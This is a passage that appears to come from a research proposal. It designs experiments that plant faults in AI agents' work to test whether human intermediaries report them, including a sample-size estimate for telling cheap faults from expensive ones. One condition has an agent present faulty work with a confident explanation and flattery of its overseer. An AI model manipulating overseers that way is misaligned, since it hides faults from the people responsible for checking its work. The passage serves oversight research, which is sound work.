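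An intermediary who misses cheap and expensive faults at the same rate lacks skill or time. One who reports the cheap faults but not the expensive ones is probably protecting the business unit. If intermediaries report 48% of the cheap faults, as in the 20-agent example, and 36% of the expensive ones, a test would need about 265 planted faults of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need somewhat more if some faults share an intermediary.

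The same experiment could measure the agents' influence on intermediaries. Some intermediaries would see faulty work with only its log, while others would also see a confident explanation from the agent and a compliment on their instructions. To test whether intermediaries make themselves indispensable, the researchers could offer a random half of them a bonus based on how well their users do without them, then send every intermediary on leave for two weeks. If users of the intermediaries offered the bonus catch more of the planted faults during those weeks, the other intermediaries had been withholding useful knowledge, or at least had seen no reason to share it.
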